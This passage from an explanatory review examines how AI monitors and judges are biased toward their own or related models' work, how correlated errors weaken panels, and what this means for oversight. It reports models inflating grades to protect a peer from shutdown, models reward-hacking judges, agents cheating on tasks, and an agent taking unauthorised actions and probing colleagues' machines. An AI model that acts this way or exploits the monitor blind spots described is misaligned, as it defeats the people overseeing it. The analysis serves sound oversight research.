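One explanation for self-attribution bias is that developers train models to behave consistently, so a model may be less likely to call an action dangerous if it took that action earlier in the conversation. Another explanation, which researchers have also suggested for self-preference, is that a model recognises its own work and judges it more favourably.

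The computer-use results support the consistency explanation, because the risk ratings fell even though the researchers had supplied the actions. Tsui's results support it too, because the models had not made the inserted mistakes. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) finds that a model tends to stick to its first answer when it can see it, but not when it is told that the visible answer came from another model. In that case, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

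The difference between on-policy and off-policy code reviews supports the explanation that monitors recognise their own work. If consistency with the conversation were enough to cause the bias, a monitor should favour any patch in its earlier turn, including one written by another model. The wording of the request is also an unlikely cause, because it was the same whichever model had written the patch.

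But if recognition alone explained the leniency, a model should also be lenient toward its own patch in a fresh conversation, and the researchers report little leniency there in the discussion of their summary. Telling a model that it wrote the patch did not make it much more lenient either. Both explanations may therefore be partly right. A model has an earlier action to defend only when the action is in its own turn, and it may defend that action more strongly when the text reads like something it would write.

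To test this, researchers could rewrite a model's patch so that it behaves identically but no longer resembles the model's usual code, then place it in a previous turn. If the leniency remains, consistency is probably enough to cause it. If it disappears, the leniency depends on the model recognising the patch as its own.

### Mistakes that a fresh conversation does not reveal

Blind spots lead a model to repeat a misunderstanding when it reviews its own work. They can't by themselves explain self-attribution bias, because they should affect the model's review of the same patch in every format. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 in fresh conversations also suggests that it could detect most of its own faulty patches. But blind spots still limit how much a fresh conversation can help.

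Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest, so these misses are not evidence of leniency.

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, found large differences between models in a test on old software. They had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, two versions of a programming language. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in the old version and 2.5 in the new one. In a separate request, each model then judged whether its converted program still behaved like the original, without being told that the conversion was its own.

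The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 conversions that had changed the program's behaviour. Six models approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all of them. In one review, that model correctly explained that the two versions divide differently, then concluded that they would behave the same because both used the same division symbol. This looks more like a reasoning error than favouritism, though Reddy and colleagues did not test the models on the same faults in other models' code.

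Models did better in *Broken by Default* (2026), where they reviewed their own code for security problems. They flagged 70 of 89 programs that the researchers had mathematically proved vulnerable, so they could often recognise weaknesses they had failed to avoid when writing the code.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's review of its own code with a review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution in a new prompt, without running it, and returned either the same program or a corrected one. Before review, 91.4% of Claude's solutions and 71.6% of GPT-5.5's were correct.

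| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own faulty solutions, so it did not overlook most of its mistakes. Claude fixed only three of its own, but GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's faulty solutions than Claude did, and it broke many working programs. Because the reviewer had to return a complete program, it may sometimes have solved the problem again instead of finding the fault. The experiment also did not test review within the original conversation, so it cannot show how much reviewing in a new prompt helped.

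A second model can still catch errors that the first misses. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from combining different models.

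## Consequences for oversight by AI monitors and judges

A company that relies on AI monitors needs to know how much harm a biased monitor would let through. Suppose the company's AI agents take 1,000 actions in a day, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor reviews each action before it runs. A monitor that misses 10% of the harmful actions lets 2 through, and one that misses 30% lets 6 through. If neither ever blocks a harmless action, their accuracy is 99.8% and 99.4%, so a test that reports only accuracy would hardly show that one lets through three times as many harmful actions as the other.

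The company could add a second monitor, which also misses 30% of harmful actions, and block any action that either monitor flags. If the two make errors independently, the second monitor misses 30% of the 6 harmful actions that get past the first on an average day, so 1.8 get through. If the second monitor misses two thirds of the actions the first one missed, 4 get through. Adding it then stops 2 more harmful actions a day, rather than the 4.2 it would stop if the errors were independent.

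The new monitor's own miss rate is 30% in both cases, so testing each monitor separately can't reveal the difference. The company has to run both on the same harmful actions and count those that both miss. If each monitor misses a share m of the harmful actions, and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

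If two monitors each miss 30% of harmful actions (m = 0.3) and their misses are independent, 9% of harmful actions get past both. If one monitor misses two thirds of the actions the other misses, 20% get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between their misses.

Adding a second monitor also causes more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly blocks 2% of the 980 harmless actions, one monitor causes about 20 false alarms a day and two cause up to 39. The company could block only the actions that both monitors flag, but then it would let through every harmful action that either monitor missed. That would be between 8 and 10 harmful actions, more than with one monitor.

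### Five ways to arrange the checking

Different biases raise the miss rate in different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What threatens it | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model checks its own work in the same conversation | Self-attribution bias | A fresh conversation | Mistakes the model can't recognise |
| One copy of a model checks another | Self-preference and very similar errors | A different model | Errors that most models share |
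| A judge from another developer checks the work | Shared errors and a shared taste for model-written text | Measuring how far the errors overlap | Errors that every judge makes |
| A model grades a peer whose survival depends on the grade | Peer-preservation | Leaving the consequence out of the prompt | Clues to the consequence elsewhere |
| A judge's scores train the next model | The new model learns the judge's quirks | Testing the result with people or a separate judge | Quirks that both judges share |

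The table omits label effects because most judges gave lower marks to work labelled as AI-written. Nobody appears to have tested whether monitors react to agents in the same way, but if they do, the label would cause false alarms rather than misses.

Peer-preservation has the simplest remedy, because a grader that isn't told a low grade leads to shutdown should not inflate grades to protect a peer. A company could have one model grade the work and separate software apply the shutdown threshold. This would fail if the grader could read the shutdown policy in the company's files or infer it. The same precaution makes sense when a model grades staff, since models protected a human employee about as much as an AI peer.

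### Why a judge from another developer may repeat the errors

A judge from another developer probably learned from much of the same public text as the model it is checking, through similar training methods, even though it is not reviewing its own work. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert advice, summarises an audit that traces similar behaviour across model families to shared training text and methods, and to training one model on another's output. In that audit, judges that depended more closely on the model they were judging were more likely to approve its work too readily.

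To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, researchers have to allow for the fact that accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for this called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

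Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.42.

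Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, because a capable judge resembles other capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama answered 51% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 41%.

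Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself, whoever wrote it. An answer key would expose such shared mistakes, but hiding the author would not.

The researchers also compared 130 models that anyone can download and found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

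### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

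effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to almost two. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

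On this task and two related ones, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and a user without human labels couldn't have known which to pick. A panel still protects against choosing a poor judge.

When nine models reject a narrow majority view, they may share a defensible reading rather than an error, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed. Human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same measure, but the comparison favoured them because a human vote defined the right answer. The models were also worth only about two votes when they chose the better of two answers, so the result does not depend on one kind of question.

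If two monitors' misses had the correlation that Kohli found, 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions in the invented example would get past both, compared with 1.8 if their misses were independent. This is only a rough guide, because misjudging a sentence is a different error from missing a harmful action.

Models share mistakes on other tasks too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. That comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research,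 and a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing a judge with different errors

Adding another copy of the same model to a panel of monitors or judges helps least. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By Kohli's formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

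Retraining a model from the same starting point does little to produce a second judge with independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

A model from a different developer is usually better than a copy of the same model, but it may still make the same errors. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge built specifically to make such decisions. Possible causes include habits that all the judges learned in training, conventions missing from the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters. Clearer instructions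 could correct some of these errors without replacing the judge.

A weaker monitor can still be worth adding if its errors differ enough from the stronger monitor's. Suppose a strong monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and a weak one misses 30%. If their misses were independent, the weak monitor would catch 70% of the actions that the strong one missed. If their misses had a correlation of 0.24, the average between different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, it would catch only about 22%.

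The weak monitor helps only if the company lets it stop an action or call for a review. In a majority vote, several weak judges could outvote a strong one that was right. A weak monitor will probably also raise more false alarms, and someone has to deal with them.

### Judges related to the models they grade

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, which can create a hidden relationship between a judge and the model it grades. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against each other.

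The researchers' leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the leakage score, which averages the two results, is 20%.

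The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how each judge was related to the model that wrote the training text.

| Relationship between judge and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same developer | 2.8% |

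Older series may have scored low partly because their judges were weaker. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 may have had less consistent preferences.

The score also cannot detect a bias that both judges share. It was high in every pair that included Gemini (16% to 28%) but close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. Those two may have been fair to each other's students, or they may have liked the same style, so that their preferences cancelled out. A company that replaced GPT-4o with Llama to get an independent judge could therefore see the two agree and wrongly conclude that neither was biased.

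### When the judge's scores train the next model

A judge can also train a new model by choosing between the model's answers, which is closer to how developers use judges for rewards. When Li and colleagues trained students on the judges' choices instead of their text, the leakage score was 5.2%, which suggests that a judge passes on less of its style by grading than by writing. However, the students made only one pass through this training, and longer training gives a model more chances to learn a judge's preferences.

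Using several judges doesn't fully solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies models that learn to earn high scores without doing better work, and separates errors specific to one judge from errors that all judges share. Suppose five judges all give confident-sounding answers one point too many, and each makes random errors of about one point. Averaging the five scores cuts the random error to about 0.45 points but doesn't reduce the extra point for confidence. Training will then make the new model sound more confident, and a developer who looks only at disagreements between the judges won't notice the problem because they all make the same error.

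Differences between models can help in training. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from smaller models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model learned more when its mistakes overlapped less with the smaller model's, even after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. The smaller model's labels apparently contained knowledge that the larger one lacked. A developer choosing a judge for training therefore has a reason to look for errors that differ from those of the model being trained, as well as high accuracy.

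### Which precautions researchers have tested

| Precaution | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding authorship | Tested through experiments on labels | Preferences for wording remain |
| Reviewing in a fresh conversation | Tested directly on code and agents' actions | The model keeps its blind spots |
| Mixing judges from several developers | Tested on language, law and preference tasks | Most errors overlap |
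| Using checkable answers | Tested in mathematics, code and simple instructions | Judges can still favour their own failures |
| Calibrating on human-labelled cases | Tested on chatbot answers by older models | Needs new labels for each kind of task |
| Hiding the consequences of a grade | Tested only as an experimental baseline | The grader may find out |

Hiding authorship is easy and removes any effect of a name, but a judge can still respond to style. Li and colleagues' judges identified their own students' texts with accuracy near or below chance, yet still favoured those texts. A small classifier trained to match texts to students was right 82.4% of the time, so the texts did carry traces of the models that had taught their writers. Telling a judge to ignore authorship is less effective still. It reduced the preference in the hiring study without removing it, and a similar attempt by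 Li and colleagues had no benefit.

When a model must check its own work, the remedy with the clearest support is a fresh conversation, which restored much of the accuracy that GPT-5 lost when rating its own code. Mixing judges can reduce self-preference, because each judge's preference for its own work counts for less in an average. *Three Ceilings* cites research in which using several judges together reduced self-preference under objective criteria but did not eliminate it.

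Developers calibrate a judge by collecting cases that people have already judged, measuring the judge's bias on those cases, and adjusting its later scores to compensate. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge, on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on text GPT-4 had written. They measured how often GPT-4 chose that model's answer when people preferred the other, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points before calibration and 7.3 after. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it only to 15.6, and with paraphrased answers it was 18.7.

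Rewriting looked more useful in another of their experiments, where removing stylistic features cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The two tests used different cases and measures, so it is unclear when rewriting helps.

Calibration can correct a constant bias, but not one that is larger for faulty work, as GPT-5's was when it rated its own code. The size of a bias can also vary between documents, as Popov found with filenames. A correction measured on chatbot answers may therefore be wrong for an agent's actions.

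It is often best not to rely on a judge where software can settle the matter. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 AI agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. They used software to check whether each agent had cheated, and needed judges only to interpret text, for example to decide whether an agent had called cheating normal.

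For that work, Ozer and colleagues used two models from different developers as judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. They accepted a code if both judges agreed on it, and one researcher settled the 85 disagreements. Another researcher independently coded a random 20% of the items. The judges and both researchers worked without information about which model had written a text or which experimental condition it came from.

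The human check was worth doing. The two judges agreed on 93.0% of the texts when looking for claims that cheating was normal, but such claims were rare, so judges who almost always answered "no" would also agree most of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.52, and the human coder's kappa with the final codes was 0.41. For reports that a teammate had cheated, which are easier to identify, the kappas were 0.89 and 0.86.

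Ozer and colleagues say that self-preference is unlikely to have favoured GPT agents, although GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and one of the seven models in the study. Their precautions make a large effect less likely, but they did not run a version without them, so the study does not show how much bias each precaution removes. If both judges make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for a person to settle, so only the 20% sample could reveal the mistake.

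### The case for AI oversight

A biased monitor can rarely be replaced by a careful expert who reads everything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code produces 2.6 million public code changes a week on GitHub, where programmers share code, and human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. If people had to approve every change, they would probably tire and check the changes less carefully.

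AI judges are also cheap. Ozer and colleagues spent $26.23 to have two AI judges code 1,452 items, less than two cents per item, and estimate that the same work would have taken human coders weeks. At that price, a company can check every action instead of a sample.

Human reviewers also miss many harmful actions. At the rates in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the paid testers would miss about 17 of the 20 harmful actions in the invented example, while the monitor would miss about 2. A lenient monitor that missed 30% would still miss only 6. Trained reviewers with more time would presumably do better than these testers, but a company has to compare its monitor with the people it can employ.

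People can also fail to act on a correct warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the height of the attack, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

These are good reasons to use AI monitors, but not to remove people from the process. People with limited time could sensibly check a random sample of the actions that monitors approved, as well as those on which the monitors disagreed. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of 1,000 items, which a person who checked only split votes would have missed.

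### What developers do now

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, during internal use, a model designed to work for long periods took actions its users had not authorised. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of a model's actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something a user would not approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

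To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no miss rate. Severity is also a matter of judgment, and one of the misses OpenAI classed as low-severity was a model exploring other running machines without a good reason, including failed attempts to reach some that belonged to other employees.

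OpenAI also monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not extended its usual safeguards to the internal tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident. OpenAI has since said that it is putting significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring.

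The failure at Hugging Face therefore came from problems with coverage and response rather than leniency, since a monitor can't be lenient about actions it doesn't review. But the choice of monitor matters more as coverage grows. OpenAI did not say in its July account which model reviews the agents. If that model is closely related to them, they may share blind spots, even if it always works in a fresh conversation.

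Anthropic also uses its own models to measure its progress. They make the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. The index will be too high if these models overrate Claude's contribution and too low if they underrate it. The studies of self-preference don't show which is more likely, because Claude models favoured their own work in some tests and marked it down in others. Anthropic could find out by having people and another developer's model rate a sample of the same work.

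None of these accounts measures a deployed monitor's leniency toward AI. OpenAI's replay and Anthropic's tests of Claude Code measure how many harmful actions a monitor catches, but not whether it would have caught more if a person or an unrelated model had taken them. To measure that, a developer would have to plant harmful actions in realistic work and vary only their source.

Such a test can be small if the bias is large. A developer would need about 60 harmful actions from each source to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 30%, and about 1,800 from each to have the same chance of distinguishing 10% from 13%. In the invented company, where 20 of every 1,000 actions are harmful, 1,800 harmful actions would take 90 days to occur naturally, and someone would have to find the ones the monitor had missed.
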